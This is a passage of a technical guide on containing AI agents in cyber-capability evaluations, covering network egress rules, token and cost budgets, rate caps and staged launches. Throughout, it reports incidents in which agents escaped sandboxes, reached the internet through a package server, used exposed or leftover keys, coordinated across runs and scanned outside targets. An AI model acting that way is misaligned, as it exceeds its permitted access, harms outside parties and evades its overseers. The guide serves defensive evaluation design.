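The scope for the example batch of 1,000 runs lets agents install software packages but otherwise limits them to the target. To enforce this, the team needs network rules for egress, the traffic that leaves a sandbox. There are roughly five arrangements, and a team should normally choose the strictest one that still lets its tasks work.

### From no network to the open internet

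The strictest arrangement allows only the connection to the model, and even that doesn't have to start in the sandbox. On the platform that METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes, the harness calls the model from outside, and the sandbox holds neither a key to the model nor the address of the service behind it. This arrangement works for tasks that come with everything they need, such as fixing a bug or attacking a program that runs next to the agent. The agent can usually still reach the other containers (separately packaged pieces of software) in its own run, so METR recommends cutting off any container that holds reference solutions or hidden tests. Most of the work comes before launch, because someone has to stock the sandbox with every compiler, library and data file an agent might need, and rebuild it when one turns out to be missing.

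An internal copy of software packages lets agents install what they need during the run without contacting the public registries where programmers publish their work. That is enough for many programming and cybersecurity tasks. If the copy is a fixed set of files, agents can reach only those files, but the team must choose which packages to include and when to update them. A server that fetches each package from the public registry on request saves that work, but it lets agents reach a machine with its own route to the internet. OpenAI's package server could fetch files this way.

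Stored copies of web pages suit reading-heavy tasks, such as answering a research question. Agents can't post or log in anywhere, but they can read anything on the pages, including any published solutions to the test. The copies go out of date, and interactive sites don't store well. Some "caches" also pass requests on to live sites. OpenAI ran a web cache that gave some research workloads controlled access to internet content. On 26 May, agents used it to find six publicly exposed Hugging Face access keys, then wrote to the platform with them. A cache that only served stored pages could not have passed those requests on. OpenAI has no evidence that the May incident was connected to the July attack.

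An allowlist of live sites is for tasks that need current information or a particular outside service, and it needs regular upkeep. METR's strict level accepts only exact names, so a download from Hugging Face fails unless the team also lists the separate addresses that deliver the files. Requests usually go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on permitted requests and refuses the rest. Software that ignores the proxy settings, as Java programs do, can't reach any of the listed sites. Filtering by name also gives limited protection. Docker, whose container software is common in testing, warns that its filter doesn't inspect the content of the traffic and should be one of several layers of security.

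Open internet access permits any task, but it also lets the agent reach anyone online. The network rules need no upkeep, but a person or an automated monitor has to watch the runs constantly, which open access can make harder. For example, in most configurations on METR's platform, a sandbox with unrestricted access bypasses the proxy, so the team loses both the proxy's request log and its limits.

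### Approved services that lead further

An agent can reach the services on its allowlist and also whatever those services will contact on its behalf. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the package server.

METR notes that if a team permits a range of addresses that includes a load balancer (a machine that distributes traffic for many websites), the agent can reach all of those sites.

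Services that several runs share also connect those runs to one another. With 100 runs active at once, a single server where agents can store text connects 4,950 pairs of runs, and later runs can read the stored text too. Agents can use such a channel without exploiting a vulnerability. For example, OpenAI had given many workloads the same credentials for the package server so that they could install software, and the agents used those credentials to build their first message board.

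Material that agents leave on a shared server can also remain there after their run ends. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of OpenAI's package server, and used it to regain administrator rights.

A public website can serve the same purpose. UK AISI's agents left messages for one another on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. The malicious code in the longest campaign was a proposed change to a project there. If the institute had put GitHub on an allowlist so that agents could download tools, both routes would have stayed open unless it had also blocked agents from writing to the site.

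### Building a boundary that holds

The simplest protection against shared services is to give each run its own. METR's platform runs a separate proxy for each run at its strict level, and its rules stop one run's containers from reaching another's. Allowlists can also be separate. *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy*, a demonstration from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, lets one sandbox copy code from GitHub and blocks another from doing so. Each run can also have a small server that supplies packages from a fixed copy. A hundred of these servers use more memory than one shared server, but none can carry a message between runs, and the harness can delete each one when its run ends.

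If a run has to use a shared or outside service, read-only access removes much of the danger. By default, METR's proxy accepts only the types of web request meant for reading, and an agent can copy a GitHub project but not upload changes to it. Such a rule would have blocked both the proposed code change in UK AISI's test and the malicious package that a Claude model published. But METR points out that the rule limits only the type of request, not what information the agent puts into the web address or what the site does in response.

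Passwords and access keys belong outside the sandbox. On METR's platform, even the harness doesn't hold the model provider's key. It uses a short-lived token tied to the person who launched the evaluation. If a task needs a private file from an outside site, the proxy can add the site's key after the request has left the sandbox. The team still has to restrict the key to particular pages, because some pages send back the request they receive, and the agent would see the key in the reply. The agent can also do anything the key permits on those pages, so the key should permit as little as possible.

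This does not protect against keys that agents find elsewhere. OpenAI's agents first got into Hugging Face accounts with keys that were exposed on the public internet, and only a working network boundary would have kept the agents from reaching those keys.

A boundary that depends on one setting fails when that setting is wrong. After its incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on the test environment's configuration when it needed several layers. Suppose a team has two network layers, each with a mistake in one batch out of 100. If the mistakes are independent, both layers fail together in one batch out of 10,000. But if both layers read the same settings file, one typo can open both, and they may still fail together in one batch out of 100. OpenAI now requires one layer at the sandbox and an independent one in the surrounding cluster, the group of machines that run the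 sandboxes.

The agent must not be able to change either layer. On METR's most restrictive networks, the host machine enforces the rules from outside the sandbox's virtual machine, so code inside can't loosen them. Configuration files need protection too. By default, UK AISI's Inspect refuses to give a Docker sandbox write access to folders on the host machine, partly because an agent could edit the configuration and give later runs more access than the testers intended. In an incident on 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained control of a cluster and created public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI then blocked agents from creating such entry points.

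OpenAI first responded to the incident on 20 July by denying all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes, and it later removed the package server from that environment. Under its new design, high-risk workloads get no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for specific tasks. Other workloads may fetch live pages through that service only case by case.

Anthropic had already set its own clusters to block outbound traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April. But that drive did not cover the partner's environment where its three incidents happened. Anthropic now asks partners to run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model, and it has moved its own high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation.

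### Checking the network before each batch

Platforms have different network defaults, so a team can give its agents internet access without meaning to. METR's sandboxes start with no internet access, while those of E2B, a sandbox provider, start with full outbound access, according to E2B's *Internet access*. Inspect generates a Docker configuration with no network, but if a team supplies its own configuration, it completely replaces the generated one, and Docker provides outbound internet by default. Someone who writes a custom file just to set a memory limit could therefore connect every run to the internet.

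Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. It lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Reading the settings before launch, as METR recommends, isn't enough on its own, because they can behave differently from what a reader expects. METR's platform doesn't yet test the isolation automatically, so the team should also try some connections. Microsoft's *Control egress*, which documents the company's cloud sandboxes, recommends testing an allowed and a blocked site from inside the sandbox once the rules have taken effect. A fuller check for a batch might go like this:

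1. Start one sandbox with exactly the settings of the batch.
2. From inside it, request pages from several public websites, by name and by numerical address. Every request should fail. Confirm from another machine that the sites are up, because a request to a dead site fails anyway.
3. Try to reach another run, the scorer, the harness and the cloud provider's internal addresses. These attempts should fail too.
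4. Install a package and contact the target, using the same tools as the agents. Both should work.
5. Try to upload a file to the package source. This should fail.
6. Look up every fictional company, domain and package name in public records. No match should turn up.

The tester has to look for a real reply from the destination. In some of METR's configurations, the proxy accepts a connection before reaching the destination, so a simple scan would show every port as open.

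The last step would have caught the fictional target in the Irregular tests that shared its name with a real website, but it can't catch every problem with invented names. In another of those incidents, a document in the scenario told employees to install a package that did not exist. A lookup would have found no match, but the model could publish a malicious package in the real registry because the name was free. Step 2 would have revealed the open connection that made this possible. Domain endings such as .test and .example are safe because internet standards reserve them so that nobody can register them, but they make it obvious that the company is fictional. A team that wants a more realistic name can register its own domain and leave it empty.

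A fixed list of attempts finds only the gaps that somebody thought of. Anthropic therefore asks partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses too, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to get out. This should be done under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model should be told to stop and report if it succeeds. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

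### Tests that need the live internet

Some evaluations lose much of their value on a closed network. A model that can't look things up, download new tools or study the target's public presence, as a real attacker would, may seem less dangerous than it is. A weaker argument for allowing internet access is that released models will have it anyway, so it is better to discover bad behaviour in a test. But released models normally have their filters on, and the test puts outsiders at risk who never agreed to take part.

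When an outside evaluator wants to give a pre-release model internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs in which the model acts outside its scope.

This condition is hard to meet. If 8% of 1,000 runs went out of scope, as in UK AISI's test, a monitor that caught 95% of them would still miss about four. The monitor would also have to act quickly. The malicious package from the Irregular test was online for only about an hour, yet 15 real systems ran it. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards can't meet the condition. Anthropic's new classifier for its internal evaluations has a better chance, because it can block an attempt to escape before the tool call runs. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening.

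Few teams can probably meet Anthropic's condition today for long hacking runs on the open internet, but many can avoid having to. UK AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, and a copy of the packages or a read-only allowlist could have provided most of them. If agents have to research a target, the team can split the test into one run that gathers information from stored pages and another that attacks a sealed copy of the target. This makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker would go back and forth between research and attack.

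A few tests will still need live access. For high-risk runs, METR recommends pairing network isolation with human approval of tool calls. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each call would need nearly 17 hours to review ten runs of 300 calls each, which is feasible for a small, important test. A thousand such runs would take almost 1,700 hours.

Adding tighter controls also delays testing. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident, although it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. About two months later, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that the controls on internet access were in place and that most evaluation work could resume.

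### An allowlist for the 1,000 runs

The example batch doesn't need live sites. The team gathers the packages that its 200 known solutions use, adds common tools for analysing programs, and freezes the collection. Each run gets its own small servers, which provide these files and have no internet connection. The rules block everything not in the table.

| Destination | What the run may do there | Reason |
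| --- | --- | --- |
| The run's own target program, at one address and port | Send and receive anything | Attacking this program is the task |
| The run's own server for Python packages | Download only | Agents need programming libraries to write and test their attacks |
| The run's own server for system packages | Download only | Some tasks need extra compilers or debuggers; the team can drop this entry for the others |
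| The run's own name-lookup service | Look up the three destinations above | Programs find them by name; the service refuses all other names, because forwarding them to the internet would create another indirect path |

The model's interface isn't on the list because the harness calls it from outside. The public package registries are left off because they accept uploads as well as downloads. GitHub is also left off, so if a known solution uses a tool from there, the team copies it into the collection before the batch starts. A rate cap, not the list, limits how many requests a run may send.

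The main risk is an incomplete package collection. If 3% of 1,000 runs need a package that the team left out, 30 runs may fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. The package servers can log requests for files they don't have, so a small trial run should reveal the most common gaps. If the team finds another gap halfway through the batch, adding the package helps only the later runs, and the team has to repeat the earlier attempts at the affected tasks to keep the results comparable.

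## Setting budgets for actions, tokens, time and money

The allowlist confines the example batch to a few destinations, but an agent can still send them any number of requests and run indefinitely. To set an action budget, the team has to choose what to count and how much of it to allow.

### What each meter misses

Suppose an agent's first tool call starts a background script that sends one request a second, and the agent checks on it once an hour for eight hours. The script sends 28,800 requests, but the agent makes only nine tool calls. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the context, and the whole context is counted again at every turn, the agent uses about 90,000 tokens, a small fraction of a budget of several million.

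| Meter | What it bounds well | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages or turns | An agent that is stuck in a loop | Anything a single turn sets off; condensing a conversation can also lower its message count |
| Tool calls | The number of separate actions | The size of each action |
| Tokens | The model's reading and writing | Scripts that run without the model, and time spent waiting |
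| Clock time | How long a run can exist | How much happens in that time |
| Working time | The same, without penalising a run for queues | Processes that carry on while the run waits |
| Cost | The bill for the model | Often machines and paid tools, and any model without a listed price |
| Outside effects, such as requests sent or accounts created | The activity that can harm others | Any effect that nobody thought to count |

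Which unit to budget depends on the agent's tools. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prefer tool calls to tokens, because calls determine how much outside information an agent can gather and a token budget is hard to set in advance. That makes sense for the search agents they studied, where each call is one query or one page. It works less well for an agent with a command line, because a single call could start the script described above.

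A token budget needs to specify which tokens count. Because the model rereads the earlier text on each turn, a run of 100 turns that each add 2,000 tokens uses about 10 million tokens, though only 200,000 of them are new. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for models that counts each piece of text once, so the same run would count as about 200,000 tokens. UK AISI's Inspect counts everything by default, but testers can have it count only the model's output, or count input at, say, a tenth of its size.

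When a meter counts all tokens, usage grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. In the same example, 4 million tokens last for about 63 turns and 20.7 million for about 143. A cap five times as large allows little more than twice as many turns, unless the harness condenses the conversation.

Cost limits are harder to apply to unreleased models, which may have no public price. In the agent software described in Docker's *Budget*, a model without a price adds nothing to the total cost, although the user sees a warning. Inspect reports an error if a team sets a cost limit and any model in the evaluation lacks a price. This is safer because the team has to assign the missing price before it can rely on the limit.

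A per-agent budget doesn't cap a run's total spending if agents can start sub-agents. If each agent may spend $5 and the main agent starts 40 others, the run can spend $205. Docker avoids this by having all agents under one named budget share a single limit. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to spending caps on Anthropic's hosted agents, describes a similar cap on the combined model costs of the main agent and all its sub-agents.

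### How Inspect applies a limit

Inspect can apply limits at three levels. A limit on a sample, Inspect's term for one attempt at a task, covers the whole run. Testers can also limit a block of code, for example to cap an opening search at 200,000 of the run's 500,000 tokens. They can also set a limit on a particular agent that applies whenever it is called.

In Inspect, reaching a sample limit ends the run. Reaching the limit on a block of code raises an error instead, and if the testers have written code to catch it, the run can go on to its next step, such as writing up the findings. When an agent that is the run's main solver reaches its limit, the run ends. If the testers' code called the agent directly, that code gets the unfinished work back and can determine the next step. If a model called the agent as a tool, the model gets only a notice.

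Inspect's limits can let runs use more than a tester might expect. Inspect gives a sub-agent a new copy of its limit each time a model calls the sub-agent, so one limited to 500,000 tokens could use 5 million over ten calls. When limits are nested, tokens count towards every open limit, but Inspect checks messages against only the innermost one, so a loose inner message limit overrides a strict outer one. A token limit on the whole sample is a better backstop in both cases.

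Inspect also excludes model calls by its built-in monitors and approvers from a run's token and cost limits. Close supervision therefore doesn't shorten a run, but the team has to budget for it separately.

Most limits allow some overshoot, because the software checks them only between steps. In Avilla's demonstration, a session with a cap of $0.10 stopped at $0.12, since the software let the request that exceeded the cap finish. One extra request hardly matters on a cap of $10, but 40 sub-agents could each have a request in progress. The overshoot can be much larger with time limits. Docker's time limit doesn't interrupt a command that has already started, so a command that hangs could keep a run going indefinitely. UK AISI recommends a separate timeout for commands, and in one of its examples a 15-minute run allows each command three minutes.

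Tools differ in what happens when a session reaches its budget. In Docker, the stop is final. The sessions Avilla describes pause with their files and conversation intact, and continue if someone raises the cap. The demonstration session had written nothing when it reached its ten-cent cap, and finished its report at $1.83 after the cap was raised to $5.

Whichever the team chooses, the harness should record which limit ended each run and keep that separate from the score, as Docker does. Otherwise a censored run, whose true outcome is unknown, looks like an ordinary failure. The record also helps after an incident. When many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once, METR could only infer that an outside process had probably killed them. It based this partly on not having seen agents discuss a shared end to their budgets.

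Inspect has no built-in limit on outside effects, but testers can write their own. For the example batch, a custom limit could end a run once its package server has handled 1,000 downloads.

### Keeping the meter out of the agent's reach

An agent that controls its sandbox can change any counter inside it, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by deleting a log to free up disk space. Some agents in the July incident realised that they could edit or delete logs in their own containers, and METR reports that they correctly concluded these were not the official records. Budget counters should likewise be kept outside the agent's sandbox.

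Each meter belongs at a point the activity has to pass through. The harness makes the model calls, so it can count turns, tokens and cost. This works only if the sandbox has no model key of its own, because the harness can't count calls made with that key. The proxy or package server can count network requests, including those from a script the agent started hours earlier. A clock on the host machine can measure how long the run has lasted, and the host can shut down the sandbox if the harness hangs.

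The harness can measure less when the agent's own loop runs inside the sandbox, as with some commercial coding agents. Inspect can still count the agent's model requests by routing them through a bridge. But it can't track when commands the agent runs on its own are executing, so its measure of working time can be too low. Clock time and a count at the network boundary still cover those commands.

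### Choosing the figure from a pilot

A sensible budget is hard to guess from the task description. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. Token use on the same problem differed by a factor of up to 30. Experts' ratings of how long a problem would take a person predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes needed more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

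A single trial run can make token estimates much more accurate. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), one run costing eleven cents reduced the typical error in predicting an unseen coding task's token use, across different task descriptions and effort settings, from 161% without any measurement to 36%.

The pilot should use the same model as the batch, since Bai and colleagues found that two of their models used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem, on average, than a third. It should also use the same tools and network rules. A procedure might go like this:

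1. Run a sample of the tasks with limits well above what the team expects them to need. These are the loosest limits any run will have, so launch only a few at a time and have someone watch them.
2. Plot the tokens that the successful runs used. Leave out the failures, which say more about how long an agent keeps trying than about how much work the task takes.
3. Decide what share of the successes to keep, and read off the cap.
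4. Multiply the cap by the number of runs, and check that the team could afford this total in money and machine time.

Suppose the successful runs in the pilot used a lognormally distributed number of tokens, which means that the logarithms of the totals follow a bell curve. The median is 4 million and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 1, so about two-thirds of the successes used between 1.5 and 11 million tokens, and a few used far more. The cap is then:

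cap = 4 million × e^z

Here z is 1.645 to keep 95% of successes and 2.326 to keep 99%. The table applies this to 1,000 runs, of which 400 would succeed with unlimited tokens and the other 600 would run until they reached the cap.

| Successes kept | Cap per run | Worst-case total | Expected total | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 9.3 million | 9.3 billion | 7.5 billion | 320 |
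| 90% | 14.4 million | 14.4 billion | 10.8 billion | 360 |
| 95% | 20.7 million | 20.7 billion | 14.8 billion | 380 |
| 99% | 41.0 million | 41.0 billion | 27.1 billion | 396 |

Raising the share from 95% to 99% gains 16 successful runs and uses about 12.3 billion more tokens, or about 770 million per extra success. Nearly all of those tokens go to runs that fail anyway. At an assumed average price of 50 cents per million tokens, the worst-case cost rises from about $10,000 to about $20,000.

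Whether the extra successes are worth it depends on the purpose of the test. Keeping 90% of successes is probably enough to compare two models on routine tasks. But when the team wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, the slowest successes may be the most important. No model completed one UK AISI network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 20.7 million would have produced a score of zero on it. Plotting easy and hard tasks together can hide this problem, because a cap that keeps 95% of all successes might keep every easy one but only half of the hard ones. Each family of tasks should have its own plot if there are enough successes to draw one.

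A pilot can easily be too small to show the tail. With 20 successes, there is a 36% chance that the longest of them falls below the true 95% point. Cutting that chance to about 5% takes 59 successes, or nearly 150 pilot runs if 40% succeed. The same confidence about the 99% point takes 299 successes and almost 750 runs, which is most of the batch. Fitting a curve makes better use of the data but still leaves a wide margin of error. With 60 successes from the distribution above, the estimated 95% cap would usually fall between 14 and 31 million.

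Tight limits in the pilot cause an error in the estimate that is harder to notice. If the pilot had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would have recorded only the 82% of successes that finish by then. Of those, 95% finish within about 8.6 million tokens, so a cap at that level would keep only 78% of all successes. If many pilot runs reach their limit, the team should raise it and repeat those runs.

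### Whether to tell the agent its budget

Showing an agent its remaining budget can help it plan. Liu and colleagues gave search agents up to 100 uses of each tool and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 searches per question on average, often because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck. Adding a running display of used and remaining calls raised its accuracy on one set of questions from 12.6% to 14.6%. With the display and a budget of only 10 uses per tool, it scored about as well as it had with 100 and no display, at 31% lower cost. The gains were small but appeared for all three models on all three sets of questions. The models are now more than a year old, so newer ones may need the display less.

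The unit of a budget also affects how well an agent keeps to it. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that agents in simulated negotiations handled turn limits well but often failed to reach agreement before a clock deadline that the prompt mentioned only once. They did better when told the remaining time at every turn. A team that wants an agent to pace itself should probably give the budget in turns or tool calls and keep the agent updated on how much is left.

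Planning also requires some idea of how much work is left. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can estimate this. They let five models work without a budget in four settings (a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse) and logged the cost of every turn. Afterwards they replayed each record up to a given turn, told the same model how much it had used, and asked it to give a range for what it still needed or to declare the task impossible. Because the run was already over, they could compare each answer with what had happened, and the questions used none of the run's tokens.

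The estimates were poor. On successful software runs, the model's range contained the true figure 6.5% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the model underestimated what it needed more often than it overestimated. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Models that were good at the tasks were not reliably good at estimating. Extra training raised a small model's hit rate on the puzzle from 10.5% to 47%.

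The late warnings had some value. Stopping each run the first time the model's answer was "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That could be worthwhile for a company paying for routine work. In a capability test, stopping early biases the result, and the lost successes may be the surprising ones. A tester could instead have someone look at the run when the model gives that answer. The harness can send the question to a separate copy of the model, as the study did, so that the working agent never sees it.

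*BAGEN* can't settle whether to tell an agent its budget, because the models estimated their remaining budget after the work was done. The study shows how accurate those estimates were, but not how models act when they know their budget is running out. Its tasks were also short, with a cap of 2,500 tokens for the puzzle and 160 turns for the software tasks, while some test runs last for days.

Other evidence suggests that some agents give up too soon. Anthropic warns that if a budget is clearly too small, its models may refuse the task, cut it down or stop early. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross et al., 2026) tested six models on puzzles that fitted well within their token limits. In 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, the model gave up because it thought the solution would be too long. For the later Sonnet 4.5 the share was 11%, so the problem may be shrinking. *Letting Models Manage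 Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem et al., 2026) reports how four current models responded to a warning that their context, the text they can take in at once, was nearly full. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly wrapped up and answered, while the other three mostly condensed their notes and continued. Both studies concern the length of a conversation, not a total budget, but if a budget countdown has the same effect, a test that shows one will partly measure how each model reacts to warnings.

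Scarcity may also make agents less careful. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists shortages of time and budget among the conditions that can lead agents to skip safety checks. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace, adding sales targets and deadlines to the prompt raised the number of attempts to promise one item to several buyers by 51%, from 71 to 107. All five models tested made more such attempts. Part of the rise probably reflects busier agents, since the number of deals also grew, by 32%. The deadline's share of the effect is unknown because the prompt added both together. METR found that in the July incident, agents recruited others that were near the end of their budgets to take part in risky experiments serving the group.

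A team measuring what an agent can do should probably give it a generous budget and state the limit in turns or tool calls, without any language about urgency. Shortly before the end, the harness can prompt the agent for its best answer and accept a report that it found no permitted solution. This gives an agent that has nearly used up its budget a legitimate way to finish. The team should monitor those last turns at least as closely as the earlier ones.

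The pilot can check this advice for a particular model by showing the agent its budget in a random half of the runs. With 75 runs in each half and a success rate of about 40%, it would reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more, so someone should also read how the runs in each half ended.

### A budget for the 1,000 runs

If a team sets several limits, each at the level that keeps 95% of successful runs, it will lose more than 5% of them overall. Four such limits would keep only 81% if each cut off runs independently of the others. The example team therefore relies mainly on the token cap to stop runs and sets the other limits well above anything it saw in a successful pilot run. All the figures are illustrative.

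| Meter | Limit per run | Where the counter sits | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tokens, including sub-agents | 20.7 million | Harness | Keeps 95% of the successes in the pilot |
| Turns, including sub-agents | 2,000 | Harness | Catches an agent that repeats short, cheap steps |
| Clock time | 24 hours | Host machine | Matches the scope, and ends runs that are only waiting |
| Time for one command | 30 minutes | Harness | Keeps one hanging command from using up the day |
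| Model cost | $15 | Harness, at a price the team assigns | Catches runs with an unusual amount of expensive output |
| Package downloads | 1,000 | The run's package servers | Catches scripts that the other meters miss |

The runs could together cost at most about $15,000 in model use, apart from small overshoots and monitoring. The harness can replay the pilot's records against all six limits before launch. If the limits would have stopped many more than 5% of the successful runs, one of those meant as backstops is too tight.

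## Capping the rate of one run and of a whole batch

The budget for the example batch allows each run 1,000 package downloads in 24 hours, but a script could use them all in the first minute. A rate cap would spread them out.

### The token bucket

Network engineers often cap traffic with a method called a token bucket. The "tokens" are permits to send a request and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that models read. For an agent run, a proxy outside the sandbox can keep the count:

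1. The bucket starts full, with B permits.
2. New permits arrive at a steady rate of r per second. When the bucket is full, the proxy discards any more.
3. Each request spends one permit.
4. When the bucket is empty, the proxy delays further requests or refuses them.

Suppose B is 60 and r is 0.5, and an agent installs software that consists of 100 files. The first 60 requests pass immediately and the other 40 follow at one every two seconds, so the installation takes about 80 seconds. If the agent then stops sending requests, the bucket refills in two minutes, and it never holds more than 60 permits however long the agent stays idle.

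In any period of t seconds, a run can spend only the permits it had at the start, which are at most B, and those that arrive during the period, which are at most rt. So:

requests in t seconds ≤ B + rt

The example run can therefore send at most 60 + 0.5 × 3,600 = 1,860 requests in an hour. *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, applies the same bound to bytes. A team worried about leaks should cap bytes too. In July, an agent at OpenAI used the package server to download a 731 MB private file, and a cap on requests would hardly have slowed the download.

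The size of the bucket matters as much as the refill rate. Juniper's *Determining Proper Burst Size for Traffic Policers* warns that a very large bucket lets traffic through at full speed until the saved permits run out. If 100 idle runs each had 2,000 saved permits, together they could send 200,000 requests almost at once, compared with 6,000 if each bucket held only 60.

The team also has to choose between delaying and refusing excess requests. A refusal may prompt a persistent agent to look for another route, while a delay looks like a slow network. But delayed requests pile up. If a script sends one request a second for an hour, 1,740 are still waiting at the end, and sending them would take another 58 minutes. The proxy therefore has to delete a run's queue when someone stops the run. It should also limit the queue's length. Linux's built-in token bucket filter does this, according to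 the manual page hosted by LARTC, a guide to Linux networking.

### How much can happen before someone intervenes

If it takes 30 minutes to stop a run, the example run can send 60 + 0.5 × 1,800 = 960 requests in that time. A hundred such runs can send 96,000.

The time in this calculation starts with the first harmful request, not with the alarm. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem, and staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm. A run could make 1,860 requests in that time. If nobody notices for three days, as may have happened at UK AISI, it could make nearly 130,000.

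In the third incident that Anthropic disclosed in July, one run scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet. At one request per target, the scan would have taken about five hours under the example cap, and a team that stopped the run within 30 minutes of the first request would have limited it to at most 960 targets. But nobody was watching the logs in real time, so the cap alone would only have slowed the scan.

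A cap on tool calls would have made almost no difference. According to the timeline in Anthropic's later assessment, the scan of addresses around the original target happened within 28 of the run's roughly 1,330 actions. If those 28 actions covered all 9,000 targets, each action reached about 320 targets on average. A limit of 10 tool calls a minute would have allowed all 28 in three minutes, so the cap has to count requests where they leave the sandbox.

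### A cap for the whole batch

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, explains that when several runs each have their own token bucket, the bucket sizes and refill rates add up. A hundred example runs can therefore send 6,000 requests at once and 50 a second after that. The chapter notes that traffic reaches the full combined burst only if every sender bursts at the same moment. Agents that start together may do this, because many begin by installing software.

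To set a cap for the batch, the team can start with the number of requests it is willing to allow before a stop. Suppose this is 10,000 in 30 minutes. With a shared bucket of 600 permits, the refill rate can be at most (10,000 − 600) / 1,800, or about 5.2 per second. If the team chooses 5 per second, the batch can send at most 9,600 requests in half an hour, a tenth of what the individual caps would allow.

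The cap must also leave enough room for normal work. If the pilot runs averaged one request a minute each, 100 runs need about 1.7 requests a second, a third of the refill rate. Demand can exceed the refill rate when the batch starts. If 100 agents each request 30 files at once, the last file arrives after eight minutes. Spreading the starts over ten minutes avoids most of this wait.

The team could instead divide the batch cap into fixed shares, but each run would then get only one request every 20 seconds, even when most of the others were idle. A shared bucket is more flexible, although ten busy runs could use its whole refill and delay the other 90. Wroclawski warns against pooling all traffic without protecting the senders that stay within their limits. The batch therefore needs both a per-run cap and a shared cap, and when the shared bucket is empty, the proxies should serve the waiting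 runs in turn.

A server shared by several runs needs its own cap, based on how much traffic it can handle. A cap on total requests catches scans, which caps on single destinations miss because a scan may send only one request to each of thousands of addresses.

Limits on simultaneous activity are easier to set up, but they don't cap the rate. UK AISI's *Parallelism*, part of the documentation for Inspect, shows how to restrict a tool to ten simultaneous connections to an outside service. That limit allows 100 requests a second if each connection lasts a tenth of a second, but only one a second if each lasts ten seconds. It also applies only to code in the harness, so it doesn't restrict a script that the agent starts in the sandbox.

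Each additional simultaneous run raises the combined total. By default, Inspect ties the number of simultaneous runs to the number of connections it has open to the model. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, Inspect adds connections while the model provider keeps up, to a default maximum of 100, and reduces them when the provider starts refusing requests. With these default settings, the number of active agents depends on the provider's spare capacity.

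### Launching in stages

A team that launches 1,000 runs at once may find a mistake only after every run has repeated it. It can instead launch ten runs, review them, launch 100 more, and start the remaining 890 only if those also look normal.

Ten runs are enough to reveal a fault that affects every run, such as an open network connection, if someone checks for it. They are much less likely to reveal rare behaviour. The table assumes runs are independent and the reviewers recognise every case.

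| Share of runs that go out of bounds | Chance of seeing at least one in 10 runs | Chance of seeing at least one in 110 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8%, as at UK AISI in July | 57% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01%, just above the rate Irregular gives | 0.1% | 1% |

Even if 110 runs are all clean, the true rate of bad runs could be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 24 bad runs among the remaining 890. Testers also can't learn from a small stage what happens when hundreds of agents find one another, as they did at OpenAI.

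The early runs have to finish before the review. In Anthropic's third incident, the model worked on its assigned target for about the first 470 actions and didn't start scanning other addresses until action 740. Someone who watched only the first hour would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The order of the tasks also matters, because a broken task could cause trouble in all five of its attempts. If the 110 early runs all use different tasks and the next 90 cover the rest, the team sees every task once before it repeats any. If every run takes its full 24 hours, the staged launch needs 11 days instead of ten, plus time for the reviews, so the team has to change the figure in the scope.

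### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts a batch automatically when errors or refused requests exceed a set level. Inspect has a simple version. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* describes settings that fail an evaluation if more than 10% of its runs, or more than five runs, have errors. But a run that reaches one of its limits doesn't count as an error. A refused connection usually just appears to the agent as a failed command, so a breaker for refused connections has to read the proxy's logs.

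Suppose that 2% of requests in the pilot were refused, mostly because of mistyped names and missing packages. The team could halt the batch when refusals exceed 10% of all requests over ten minutes. This rule would stop the batch if a package server failed. Halting is sensible in that case even though no agent has misbehaved, because agents that can't get what they need tend to look elsewhere.

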